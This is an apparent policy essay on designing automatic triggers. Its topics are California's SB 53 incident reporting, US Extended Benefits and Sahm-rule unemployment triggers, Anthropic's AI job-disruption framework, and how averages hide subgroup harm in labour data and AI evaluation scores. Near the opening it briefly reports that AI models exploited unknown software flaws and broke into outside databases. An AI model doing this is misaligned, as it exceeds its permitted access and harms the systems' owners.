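SB 53 has so far produced no public figures on incidents. The reports are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish summaries until 1 January 2027. The summaries will be anonymous and aggregated, so readers may be unable to tell whether several incidents happened at one company or more than one.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. A year after the law passed, the study still lists how to triage incident information among the choices California has to make, and it says the state will need to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. In the same year, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases. The public learned about the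 July incidents because AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them, not from any state summary.

The first summary will therefore be hard to interpret. If it lists no incidents, that could mean a safe year, poor detection or a narrow definition. The events AISI disclosed would probably not have qualified. The California Legislature ordered a yearly review of which models and companies the law should cover, but did not include the definition of a critical safety incident in that review. Starting in 2028, New York's office will be able to recommend changes to any part of the state's law.

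## How automatic triggers for unemployment benefits have worked

Congress created the Extended Benefits programme in 1970. It gives Americans who have used up their ordinary unemployment insurance more weeks of payments once unemployment in their state is high enough. The programme is an automatic stabilizer, meaning its spending expands by rule when the economy weakens, without a new vote. In its June 2026 economic framework, Anthropic proposes longer unemployment benefits if AI causes disruption on the scale of a recession. It cites Extended Benefits as a warning because the existing triggers "can fire late and unevenly", and suggests making the extension automatic and uniform across states.

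Automatic triggers for unemployment benefits have left a fuller record than most conditional commitments. The formulas are in law, and the Department of Labor publishes every state's readings each week, so anyone can check when a trigger fired and what the numbers were.

### How the extension switches on and off

Most states pay regular benefits for up to 26 weeks. The extension adds 13 weeks, or 20 in some cases, and the state and the federal government normally split the cost.

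Every state must use a trigger based on the insured unemployment rate. This is the number of people claiming regular state benefits divided by the number of jobs that unemployment insurance covers, averaged over 13 weeks. According to the regulation, Department of Labor's *Determination of "on" and "off" indicators*, the extension switches on when this average, R, meets two conditions:

- R is at least 5 percent.
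- R is at least 120 percent of the average of R₁ and R₂, the rates for the same 13 weeks one and two years earlier.

The comparison with earlier years, called the look-back, began as a simpler alternative to seasonal adjustment. Claims rise and fall with the seasons, and comparing the same weeks of different years allows for that. Seasonally adjusting every state's weekly claims was costly and difficult, according to *Why triggers fail (and what to do about it)* (Wenger and Walters, 2006), as quoted in the April 2021 policy brief *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely* (Bell, Hedin and colleagues).

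The look-back shortcut can end an extension while unemployment is still high. Suppose a state's insured rate is normally 2 percent, then jumps to 5.5 percent and stays there. In the first year, the rate is 275 percent of the average for the previous two years. In the second year, that average is 3.75 percent (halfway between 2 and 5.5), so the rate is 147 percent of it. In the third year, the rate is 100 percent of the average, and the extension ends even though the rate has not fallen. Anthropic's framework allows that AI may permanently reduce the demand for workers. In that case, the look-back would cut off support just as it became clear that the jobs were not returning.

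States can also adopt more lenient triggers. Two of these use the total unemployment rate, which comes from the monthly household survey and includes unemployed people who claim no benefits.

| Trigger | Level | Look-back | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured rate (mandatory) | 5% | 120% of the average of the last two years | 13 |
| Insured rate (optional) | 6% | None | 13 |
| Total rate (optional) | 6.5% | 110% of either of the last two years | 13 |
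| Total rate, upper level (optional) | 8% | 110% of either of the last two years | 20 |

Congress added the total-rate triggers in 1993. The Department of Labor's *Extended Benefit Triggers* (1994) concluded that these triggers covered substantially more of the people who run out of regular benefits than the insured-rate triggers did.

The extension ends when a state no longer meets any of the triggers in its law. Under the rules reproduced in FindLaw's *Extended Benefit Periods*, an extension must last at least 13 weeks, and another cannot begin until at least 13 weeks after it ends. This prevents payments from stopping and starting every few weeks, but a state that has a second wave of layoffs soon after the first may have to wait three months for benefits to be extended again.

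### Minnesota in 2020

Minnesota's insured unemployment rate averaged 5.54 percent over the 13 weeks ending 18 April 2020, and extended benefits began on 3 May, according to the Department of Labor's *Notice of a Change in Status of the Extended Benefit (EB) Program* (2020). Eight of those weeks came before the mass layoffs of mid-March, but the layoffs were so large that the other five weeks raised the average above the trigger threshold. A more gradual rise in unemployment would have taken much longer to trigger the benefits.

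| 13 weeks ending | Insured rate | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April | 5.54% | Begins 3 May |
| 24 October | 6.38% | On |
| 28 November | 4.80% | Last payments for the week ending 19 December |
| 5 December | 4.61% | Off |

The look-back made no difference that year. October's rate of 6.38 percent was 768 percent of the average for the two previous autumns, so that average must have been about 0.8 percent. The extension ended because the rate fell below 5 percent.

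The extension was badly timed for people who lost their jobs at the start of the pandemic. Congress had created a separate emergency programme, which paid 13 weeks of benefits between the regular benefits and the extension. Someone who lost a job at the end of March and qualified for every week would have used up regular benefits in late September and emergency benefits in late December. The extension, which had been available for seven and a half months, ended about a week before this person needed it. Congress filled the gap on 27 December by adding 11 weeks to the emergency programme.

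The evidence on whether the trigger was wrong about Minnesota is mixed. Bell and colleagues calculate that 7.41 percent of the state's workforce was still claiming benefits of some kind when the official rate was 4.80 percent, and that the broader figure was rising. In the extension's final week, 25,302 people were receiving it. But Minnesota had also adopted the total-rate trigger, and its total rate fell from 7.0 percent in the three months to September to 5.0 percent in the three months to November. The household survey therefore also showed a recovery, and using it instead would not have kept the extension on.

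The survey, however, counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work or are on temporary layoff, and during the pandemic it missed many who had given up looking or whom interviewers had misclassified. The number of people still claiming benefits was the better guide to whether the long-term unemployed still needed support.

### How people disappear from the insured rate

The official rate fell because it leaves out anyone on extended or emergency benefits. Suppose a state has a million covered jobs and 60,000 people claiming regular benefits, so its insured rate is 6 percent. Then 15,000 of them reach their 26-week limit and move to the extension, while nobody finds or loses a job. The insured rate drops to 4.5 percent, the extension switches off, and those 15,000 people lose the benefits they have just started to receive.

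Acosta, Mueller and colleagues (2023) traced the trigger rules through five decades of legislation in *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations*. They found that a 1981 budget act removed people on Extended Benefits from the insured unemployment rate, raised the state thresholds by a percentage point and abolished a national trigger that could switch on the extension everywhere, and that an emergency programme in the early 1990s used an adjusted rate that added back people who had recently run out of benefits. Congress used this partial fix nearly thirty years before the pandemic, but never made it part of the permanent programme.

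Bell and colleagues count 33 states and territories where the extension ended early for this reason from autumn 2020 onward, although their detailed tally for 28 March 2021 lists 32. At least 314,841 people had been receiving it. In Alabama, 29 percent of all claimants were on the extension shortly before it ended. The data do not show how many people were left with no benefits, because the enlarged emergency programme covered some of them. That coverage depended on Congress, whereas automatic triggers are meant to work without it.

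The extension also ended unevenly. On 8 November 2020, it was on in 40 of 53 states and territories, according to the Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020* (2020). Six weeks later, it was on in 24. The Department of Labor notice for 20 December includes these four states:

| State | Insured rate | Total rate | Total-rate trigger in state law | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 7.42% | 5.5% | Yes | On |
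| North Carolina | 2.19% | 6.5% | Yes | On |
| Arizona | 4.16% | 7.4% | No | Ended 12 December |
| Minnesota | 4.61% | 5.0% | Yes | Ended 19 December |

Arizona had higher unemployment than North Carolina on both measures, but only North Carolina's workers could still get the extension, because their legislature had adopted the total-rate trigger.

Uniform rules would fix that, but not if they relied on the insured unemployment rate. *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization*, the chapter by Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese that Anthropic cites, reports that in 2018 regular benefits reached 63.4 percent of people who had been unemployed for an eligible length of time in New Jersey, and 10.8 percent in North Carolina. If a tenth of the workforce in each state had recently lost their jobs, the insured rate would be roughly 6.3 percent in New Jersey and 1.1 percent in North Carolina,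 so a uniform 5 percent trigger would fire only in New Jersey.

A state can make the trigger harder to reach by shortening its regular benefits. By 2019, nine states capped them below 26 weeks, and Florida's limit could be as low as 12. People are no longer counted in the insured unemployment rate once their benefits run out, even if they are still out of work, so shorter benefits lower the rate and make the labour market look healthier.

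### Recessions in which the extension barely switched on

Before the pandemic, the usual failure was that the extension never started. The national insured unemployment rate peaked at 3.3 percent in the 1990–91 recession and 3.0 percent in the 2001 recession, and only a few states reached their triggers either time. South Dakota was the only state that did not trigger Extended Benefits in 2020, and its last period of these benefits ended in January 1981.

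The total-rate trigger would have helped, but most states did not want to pay half the cost. In 2013, while the federal government was temporarily paying the full cost, 11 states had the trigger in permanent law and 28 had adopted it only until the federal money ran out (Congressional Research Service, *Unemployment Insurance*, 2013). Politics also mattered. Acosta and colleagues found that ten of the 12 states without the trigger in 2012 had given Barack Obama a below-median share of the vote in 2008.

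Congress has instead passed temporary extensions in every recession since 1958. The 1991 and 2002 programmes began after the recessions had ended. The 2008 emergency benefits came sooner, starting in July, seven months into the Great Recession. The national unemployment rate did not reach 6.5 percent, the level of the optional trigger, until October, so an extension tied to that level nationally would have started three months later.

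The extension did eventually trigger in most states during the Great Recession, because politicians stepped in to repair the programme. In *Extending Unemployment Insurance Benefits in Recessions*, Congdon and Vroman (2021) report that 42 of the 53 state and territorial programmes switched it on between 2008 and 2012. Congress had first taken over the cost, and it later let states compare their rates with three earlier years instead of two. More than two-thirds of the people who received a first payment did so only because their state had adopted the total-rate trigger after the federal money arrived.

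Even the longer look-back was too short for California. Its extension began in March 2009, when the total unemployment rate was 9.7 percent, and ended in May 2012, when the rate was 10.9 percent. To keep the extension, the state needed a rate of 9.9 percent or less in one of the three comparison years, but by then even the earliest of them fell in the middle of the recession. Nearly 100,000 people lost the benefit. Counting people on extensions would have raised the insured rate from 3.89 to about 7.56 percent and kept the programme going until roughly September.

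Relying on Congress brought different problems. Congress had to pass 11 acts to keep the emergency programme running, and there were three breaks in coverage in 2010 alone, the longest lasting seven weeks. States could pay people for the missed weeks later, but many claimants had stopped filing and had to apply again. In December 2020, emergency programmes lapsed for only a few days, but about 185,000 Californians could not claim again until March because the state needed time to update its systems.

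No state was on Extended Benefits in the week ending 20 June 2026, and the national insured unemployment rate was 1.2 percent a week later, according to the Department of Labor (2026). In the 2001 recession, the insured rate peaked at slightly under half the peak of the total unemployment rate. At that ratio, total unemployment of 10 percent, which is roughly where Anthropic's framework calls for longer benefits, would mean an insured rate of about 4.8 percent, too low to fire the mandatory trigger in a typical state. The ratio was much higher in the pandemic because far more of the unemployed claimed benefits, so this estimate is only a rough guide.

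### The Sahm rule

A trigger based on a rise in unemployment can act sooner than one based on a high level. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed such a trigger in 2019 to send households automatic payments early in a recession. The Sahm rule is met when the average national unemployment rate over the latest three months is at least 0.5 percentage points above the lowest three-month average of the previous 12 months.

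The rule had fired early in every US recession since 1970, and it fired again when the figures for July 2024 came out. The unemployment rates first published for May, June and July were 4.0, 4.1 and 4.3 percent. Their average, 4.13 percent, was 0.53 percentage points above the previous year's lowest three-month average of 3.6 percent.

No recession followed. Sahm had doubted the signal, partly because immigration had been adding workers faster than employers could hire them, which raises unemployment without the wave of layoffs that usually starts a recession. If Congress had adopted the proposal, the government would have sent payments to households across the country while the economy was growing. The signal was a false alarm about a recession, but unemployment had risen and jobs had become harder to find. EconoTimes reported in *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in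 November* (2026) that the rule was below its threshold in November 2026.

The Sahm rule can also miss a slow rise in unemployment. If the rate rises steadily by 0.4 points a year, it never gets 0.5 points above its low of the previous 12 months, so the rule never triggers, even though unemployment would be four points higher after ten years. Recessions rarely raise unemployment this slowly, but the gradual replacement of workers by AI might. A policy that uses the rule to detect such replacement should also include a trigger based on the level of unemployment.

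### Errors in the data that set benefit length

A trigger has to use the first published figures, which statisticians later revise. State unemployment rates are especially uncertain because the survey behind them interviews few people in each state. In the Great Recession, the length of emergency benefits depended on these rates, so some states paid benefits for more or fewer weeks than the revised figures would have justified.

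In 2019, Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis used these mistakes as a natural experiment. Two states could have the same revised unemployment rate, but one might have given its workers extra weeks of benefits because its first estimate was too high. If longer benefits discourage people from taking jobs, unemployment should then rise in that state relative to the other. The economists found almost no effect. According to Congdon and Vroman's summary, lengthening benefits from 26 to 99 weeks raised unemployment by at most 0.3 percentage points.

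This suggests that a false alarm costs money but does little damage to the labour market. Acosta and colleagues give two reasons for caution. First, statisticians smooth the revised figures using later data, so if a state's unemployment falls next year, they tend to revise this year's rate down. The original estimate then looks too high, and the state seems to have received extra weeks of benefits by mistake just before its unemployment fell. This could hide some of the harm that longer benefits do. Second, the errors were brief, so people may not have had time to respond.

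Their own method compares states in similar conditions that had adopted different optional triggers. Adding 13 weeks of benefits had virtually no effect on unemployment when benefits already lasted 60 weeks or more, but raised it by 0.28 points when they were shorter. The difference makes sense because few people stay unemployed long enough for a 70th week of benefits to influence them. A false alarm at the start of a downturn, when benefits are still short, is therefore likely to raise unemployment more than one that comes when benefits are already long.

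Acosta and colleagues also checked how well officials had applied the rules. They wrote a program to calculate when each state should have been on Extended Benefits, and corrected mistakes they found in the official notices. The program matched what states paid in all but 52 of 125,970 state-weeks. The remaining errors in their data typically lasted about two weeks. Officials followed the formulas almost perfectly, so the formulas caused the late starts and early endings.

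### What a simulation of better triggers found

Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber, in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*, tested whether better formulas would have beaten Congress. Their 2022 model simulates individual workers in each state, who move week by week between jobs, layoffs, unemployment and leaving the workforce, at rates that match official data. They ran 18 designs through the years 2001 to 2015, which include two recessions. The designs combined three choices:

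- **Early trigger:** a national Sahm rule that adds 26 or 52 weeks of benefits for six months, or no such rule.
- **Level:** 26 extra weeks once state unemployment reaches 6.5 percent; or the same with 39 weeks at 7.5 percent and 52 at 8.5 percent; or all three levels plus 13 weeks at 5.5 percent.
- **Ending:** people lose their remaining weeks as soon as the trigger switches off, or keep some or all of them.

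The economists chose a national Sahm rule after comparing it with state versions. In the six months after the national rule fired, a state's unemployment rate rose by at least another point in about half the cases and fell in none. When they applied the rule to each state's own rate, unemployment often stayed flat or fell after the trigger fired, even with the threshold raised to a full point, partly because of errors in the early state figures. The national rule missed few of the steep rises that the state rules caught.

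In every design, adding the Sahm rule meant that people received extended benefits, on average, when unemployment was lower and there were more vacancies per unemployed person. Congress's actual extensions covered about as many of the long-term unemployed as the four-level design without the Sahm rule, at a similar cost, but were better timed because they came when the labour market was weaker.

A trigger that fires at the start of a recession will score badly on a measure that rewards paying benefits when unemployment is high, because unemployment is still fairly low at that point. The low score does not show that early triggers are a mistake. The argument for firing early is that it helps people who were already long-term unemployed when the recession began and supports spending before the worst of the recession.

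A better objection is that longer benefits are the wrong response at that stage. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese found that one year into a simulated recession much like that of 2008, only 0.8 percent of the workforce had been unemployed for 27 to 46 weeks. Most people who have just lost a job can't use a 27th week of benefits for another six months. A larger weekly payment helps them immediately, and Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese propose adding $50 a week in any state where the extension is in effect. The Sahm rule would be a much better trigger for larger payments than for extra weeks.

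They would also have the federal government pay the full cost of the extension and would abolish the look-back. In the simulated severe recession, abolishing the look-back would add $7.7 billion a year to the $15.7 billion the present programme would pay. In a mild recession it would add nothing, because unemployment would not stay high long enough for the look-back to matter.

Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber still favour automatic triggers, even though Congress did well in their comparison, because good decisions in past recessions don't guarantee good ones in the next. Emergency benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012 and again at the start of 2021, and in January 2014 the maximum extension in some states fell from 67 weeks to zero. Workers who know the rules in advance can plan their spending and job search, and people with jobs may feel less need to cut their spending in case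 they become unemployed.

The main obstacle to automatic triggers is how Congress counts their cost. Its budget office compares a proposed trigger with current law, which contains no future emergency extensions, so automatic benefits look expensive. The economists put the extra cost at close to zero when the comparison is with what Congress has spent in each recession over the past 40 years.

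## Checking what an average hides

A national average can barely move while one group's prospects collapse, so a trigger based on the average may never fire for that group. Anthropic's June 2026 economic framework, for example, uses an average as its primary trigger, and the company acknowledges some of this weakness.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic sorts its proposals by how badly AI disrupts work:

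| Tier | Unemployment rate | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5 percent | Capital accounts, wage insurance, training grants |
| 2 | About 10 percent | Longer unemployment benefits, aid for hard-hit industries, payments to people who cannot find a first job |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, possibly new taxes and a universal basic income |

If unemployment reached second-tier levels, Anthropic would also support rules that make firms replace workers more slowly. It considers the first-tier policies sensible in almost any scenario, so the unemployment rate mainly determines when the second tier begins.

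Anthropic chose the unemployment rate partly because it is familiar and published regularly, so there is little room to dispute whether the trigger has fired. Its other reason, that the rate "directly captures labor market health," is weaker. Anthropic writes that at 5 percent "the headline numbers look normal" even though jobs may be turning over faster than workers can adapt. It asks governments to watch other signals, including wages, underemployment and participation (the share of adults who are working or looking for work). But it sets no threshold for any of them, so no policy has to follow, however bad they get.

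Even the help meant for particular groups depends on the national unemployment rate. Aid for hard-hit industries and payments to people who cannot find a first job are both in the second tier, so neither would start until about a tenth of the labour force was unemployed. Yet Anthropic notes at the start of the framework that entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI have already had weaker employment growth. The first tier would give young adults capital accounts, but Anthropic says these do not cushion near-term job losses.

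### How a group disappears into the national rate

Suppose a group makes up 4 percent of the labour force and its unemployment rate rises from 6 to 16 percent. The national rate rises by 4 percent of those 10 points, or 0.4 points. That would take it from 4.3 percent, the latest rate when Anthropic published the framework, to 4.7 percent.

If everyone in the group lost their job and kept looking for another, the group's unemployment rate would rise by 94 points and the national rate by just under 4, to about 8.1 percent, so an entire line of work could disappear without the country reaching the second tier. A ten-point rise in one group would raise the national rate from 4.3 to 10 percent only if that group made up 57 percent of the labour force.

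People who stop looking for work make the problem worse, because they drop out of the unemployment rate. Suppose 5 people in a labour force of 100 are unemployed and 5 more lose their jobs. If those 5 all look for work, the rate doubles to 10 percent and the second tier begins, but if they all give up, the rate rises only to 5.3 percent (5 out of 95).

The unemployment rate could leave out most of a large loss of jobs, because people who stop looking for work aren't counted as unemployed. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, by Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), gives an illustrative scenario in which AI permanently reduces the number of workers by 6 percent. They assume that unemployment would rise by only 2 points, while labor force participation would fall by 4. Unemployment would then go from 4.3 percent to 6.3 percent, far short of the second tier.

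### What has happened to young workers

The most detailed evidence of a hidden decline comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models and divides them into five groups. The table gives the change in employment since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

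| Workers | Change to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the sample | +6% |
| Aged 22–25 | −2% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed groups | +10% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed groups | −11% |

Employment of the exposed young workers is now at 89 percent of its starting level, compared with 110 percent for their less exposed peers. That is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the peers' employment, up from a shortfall of 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

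Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups at the start. The young workers in those two groups therefore make up less than 6 percent of the sample, not much more than the hypothetical group above. Their job losses reduced employment growth across the sample by well under one percentage point.

Nearly half of the gap comes from employment growth in the less exposed group. A trigger based only on the gap could fire when both groups are growing but one is growing faster, so it should also require employment to fall in the more exposed group.

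Firms mostly made the change by hiring fewer young people. They did not lay more of them off, so a trigger based on layoffs would have missed it. The insured unemployment rate, which triggers the Extended Benefits programme, would miss it too. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* explains that applicants generally need about 12 months of work history to qualify, which excludes many new graduates, so longer benefits would not help them even if the programme were triggered.

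In *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found a similar pattern in the government's monthly household survey. Fewer young people were moving straight from outside the workforce into exposed jobs. Atkinson and Yamco calculated that the decline would have added only 0.1 percentage points to the national unemployment rate by September 2025, even if every missing job had left one more person unemployed.

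They also warn that unemployment figures by occupation can mislead, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. If a computer science graduate has only ever worked in a café and cannot find a programming job, the survey counts them as an unemployed café worker. A trigger based on unemployment among programmers would miss people who never found their first programming job.

### How much of the decline is due to AI

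Exposed occupations employ more college graduates, who may have struggled for reasons unrelated to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for education, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations fell from 18 points to 9. The smaller figure is better if something other than AI hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, and the larger figure is better.

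Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, and they were losing that advantage before ChatGPT appeared. By November 2022, they were roughly back to their relative position in 2018 and 2019. They kept declining for more than three years after that, which a return to normal cannot explain.

Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used government employment records and found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state. Higher interest rates probably explain some of this, and Tucker estimates that monetary policy may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* blames cautious employers who keep their staff but hire few newcomers. The bank's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* links about a third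 of the rise in young workers' unemployment to demand for AI jobs. These explanations can all be partly true.

The timing doesn't fit the AI explanation well. Tucker found that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT came out, when few companies could have known how to use it. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* makes the same objection to the payroll study. The objection works well for the first year's decline but less well for the widening since mid-2025.

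The size of the effect is uncertain too. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP payroll data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the true figure in the survey could be zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. French data show a similar change to the American payroll data. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hiring of young people fell more in exposed occupations, with no clear fall in firms' total employment.

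*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in June to August 2026 compared with the same months of the previous four years. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not searching for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. TechInformed reported that Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, also found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers exposed to AI, only tentative signs of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25.

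These results are compatible with the payroll study, because a graduate who can't get into an exposed occupation and takes another job still counts as employed. So far, young people may be losing access to certain careers more than to work in general. That is a real loss, but income support is not the obvious remedy.

Some responses can be triggered without knowing why people lost their jobs. Income support is one example, because people need an income whether the cause was AI or interest rates. But rules that slow the adoption of AI would do little good if something else caused the job losses, so a fall in one group's employment is not enough to justify them.

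### Helping everyone or the groups most at risk

The Argument opposes tying aid to groups that policymakers pick in advance, because nobody knows whom AI will affect. About ten years ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people should stop training as radiologists, yet radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. Subsidies for radiologists would have gone to people who did not need them. Targeting aid at early-career workers could be a similar mistake if AI hits mid-career workers harder. The Argument would instead strengthen unemployment insurance for everyone. Dynan and colleagues also see particular value in policies that work across many scenarios.

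This is a strong argument against restricting aid to a chosen group, but it does not require a national trigger. A government could watch many groups and, when any of them got into serious trouble, open support to everyone who met the same test of need. If young programmers set off the trigger, an unemployed 50-year-old translator could claim the same payment. Watching the wrong groups would then delay support, but it would not make anyone ineligible.

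Unemployment insurance also needs wider eligibility to serve as a general remedy. Equitable Growth, citing official figures from 2022, reports that almost three quarters of potentially eligible unemployed people did not apply for benefits. Gig workers and the self-employed usually can't claim them.

### Averages in safety measurement

The injury rate at BP's Texas City refinery was falling in the months before the refinery exploded. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), managers told the head of BP's refining business in July 2004 that the rate was the "best ever." But the plant lost containment of its materials 607 times in 2004, up from 399 in 2002. That is far too large an increase to be chance, and BP tracked the figure without managing it.

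Three workers died at the site in 2004. An executive later said that BP's leaders had considered intervening further but held back because injury rates had improved. On 17 March 2005, the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety performance that year "may be the best ever." Six days later, the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

Common accidents such as falls dominate an injury rate. Suppose a site has 98 injuries from falls and similar accidents in one year, and 2 from leaks and fires. The next year it has 78 and 4. Total injuries are down 18 percent, but injuries from leaks and fires, which can destroy the plant, have doubled. *BP ignored big safety issues* (Porretto, 2007) reported that an independent panel found BP had mistaken better injury rates for a sign that its processes were safe.

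Averaging an AI model's test scores can cause the same error. Suppose a developer tests a model in ten areas, from persuasion to virology, and will add safeguards if the mean score reaches 50. The model scores 30 in every area. Its successor scores 90 in virology and 30 in the rest, so the mean rises only to 36 and the developer adds no safeguards. If the successor had scored 20 in the other nine areas, the mean would have fallen to 27, and the successor would have looked safer than the first model despite being more dangerous.

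In real results, an average can come close to hiding a high score on one test. On OpenAI's four tests for the High level in biology, GPT-6 Astra averaged 52 percent before any adjustment for refusals, against an average pass mark of about 50. If it had scored two points lower on each test, its average would have fallen below the average pass mark, but its virology score would still have been 23 points above the pass mark for that test. OpenAI avoids the problem by giving each test its own pass mark and rating biology separately from cybersecurity.

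Averaging across people is also risky. Suppose a model enables 1 in 20 participants in a laboratory trial to succeed when they would otherwise have failed, and doesn't help the rest. The success rate rises by only 5 percentage points, but an attacker who resembles the participants it helped would get all the help they need.

### What small groups cost in false alarms

Breaking an average into parts leaves fewer people in each part, so chance affects the results more. In a random survey of 50,000 people in the labour force, a national unemployment rate of 4.3 percent has a margin of error of about 0.2 points either way. A group that makes up 1 percent of the sample has 500 people, and if 6 percent of them are unemployed, the margin is about 2 points. The margin for a change between two such readings is about 3 points.

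Watching more groups produces more false alarms. If errors are independent and each of 20 groups has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm at every reading, about one reading in three will produce at least one. With monthly readings, a false alarm within a year is almost certain. The Sahm rule had the same problem when economists applied it to individual states.

Atkinson and Yamco reduced the noise by averaging 12 months of data, which delays a steady trend by five and a half months. Payroll records are an alternative because they cover millions of people and arrive quickly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* uses ADP data to track employment by experience level and AI exposure, and the lab presents such groups as a possible leading indicator for the wider economy. But ADP's clients include too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the country. A government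 could use the payroll data to decide where to look and a larger official survey to confirm the findings.

The table shows how many people a survey needs from a group at each of two readings to have a 90 percent chance of catching the rise, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm per comparison.

| Rise in the group's unemployment | Watching one group | Watching 20 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 9 percent | 1,300 | 2,600 |
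| 6 to 11 percent | 530 | 1,000 |
| 6 to 16 percent | 160 | 320 |

These figures assume a fresh random sample each time. Surveys that interview people in clusters usually need more.

### Choosing the groups and a rule for the worst-off

1. **Start from the way the harm would arrive.** If firms cut hiring before they cut staff, age and occupation matter more than region. For AI models, each area in which a single success could be catastrophic needs its own score.

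2. **Put everyone in a group.** Then nobody has to guess whether AI will hit junior or senior workers first. People who have never had a job have no occupation, so they belong in a group defined by age.

3. **Use a measure that people cannot drop out of.** The share of all 22- to 25-year-olds who are in work falls whether those without jobs are searching or have given up. It also falls when more of them return to college, so analysts should check enrolment before they declare a crisis.

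4. **Fix the groups before looking at the results.** Atkinson and Yamco classified occupations by their exposure in 2024 and kept them in the same category throughout. Without such a rule, an advocate can nearly always find some group that is doing badly, and an official can redraw the groups to hide one. Revisions should happen on set dates.

5. **Set a minimum sample size.** Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined industries until each cell of their survey comparison had at least 500 respondents. That is a reasonable floor for large changes, but even so, their 21-point gap in professional, information and financial services could have been anything from 7 to 35 points. If a group is too small, the agency should survey more of its members or merge it with a group that faces a similar risk. Dropping it would bring back the original problem.

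6. **Compare each group with its own past.** Fairlie and Wu found that unemployment among recent graduates is nearly two points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so the comparison should use the same months. It should also use a fixed base period, so that a lasting decline does not come to look normal, as it does under the look-back in Extended Benefits. The pandemic makes 2020 and 2021 poor choices of base.

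7. **Let the worst-off group decide.** For support to workers, the trigger should fire when any group's decline is both large enough to matter and larger than its margin of error. With 20 groups, a group of 500 people would need a rise in unemployment of about 4 points to clear that margin, and a group of 2,000 about 2 points. The invented group whose rate went from 6 to 16 percent would set off the trigger easily, although the national rate had moved by only 0.4 points.

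For AI capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe, uncertainty about a test score should count in favor of triggering the safeguard. A score of 60 percent on a 60-question test has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the true figure could be 72 percent. If the threshold is 70 percent, a score of 60 percent should be enough to trigger the safeguard.

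## Setting the trigger level and testing it on past events

How readily a trigger should fire on doubtful evidence depends on what the safeguard costs and how much harm it prevents. The standard rule in decision theory is to act when

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the danger is real, L is the loss that acting would avoid, and C is the cost of acting. If C is 1 and L is 20, it is worth acting whenever p is above 5 percent. If L is 100, 1 percent is enough.

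L is usually smaller than the whole loss, because a safeguard that stops half of all attacks avoids only about half the damage. Delay reduces L further: if half the avoidable harm happens before the safeguard takes effect, L falls from 20 to 10, and p has to exceed 10 percent. A late trigger therefore weakens the case for responding. C includes the benefits that people lose while a model is restricted. Karnofsky presents conditional commitments as a way to prepare for risks without slowing technology unnecessarily, which amounts to accepting C only when p is high enough.

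The rule compares acting now with never acting, but a developer can also wait for better evidence. Suppose p is 10 percent, C and L keep their original values, and a perfect test needs one more month. Acting now incurs C, which is 1, for certain. Waiting incurs C only in the 10 percent of cases where the test finds danger, plus any harm that occurs during the month. Waiting is better unless more than 45 percent of the avoidable loss would fall in that month. Real tests make mistakes, so the true threshold is lower. A temporary restriction during the test may be better than either option if it imposes little burden.

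### When people dispute the probability

Suppose three experts put p at 1, 5 and 30 percent, and the threshold is 5 percent. The average of their estimates is above the threshold, which favours acting, but the median is exactly on it and the lowest estimate is below it. The rule does not specify which to use. If L were 200 times C, the threshold would be 0.5 percent and all three estimates would favour acting. It therefore helps to work out C/L first and then check whether the disagreement changes the decision.

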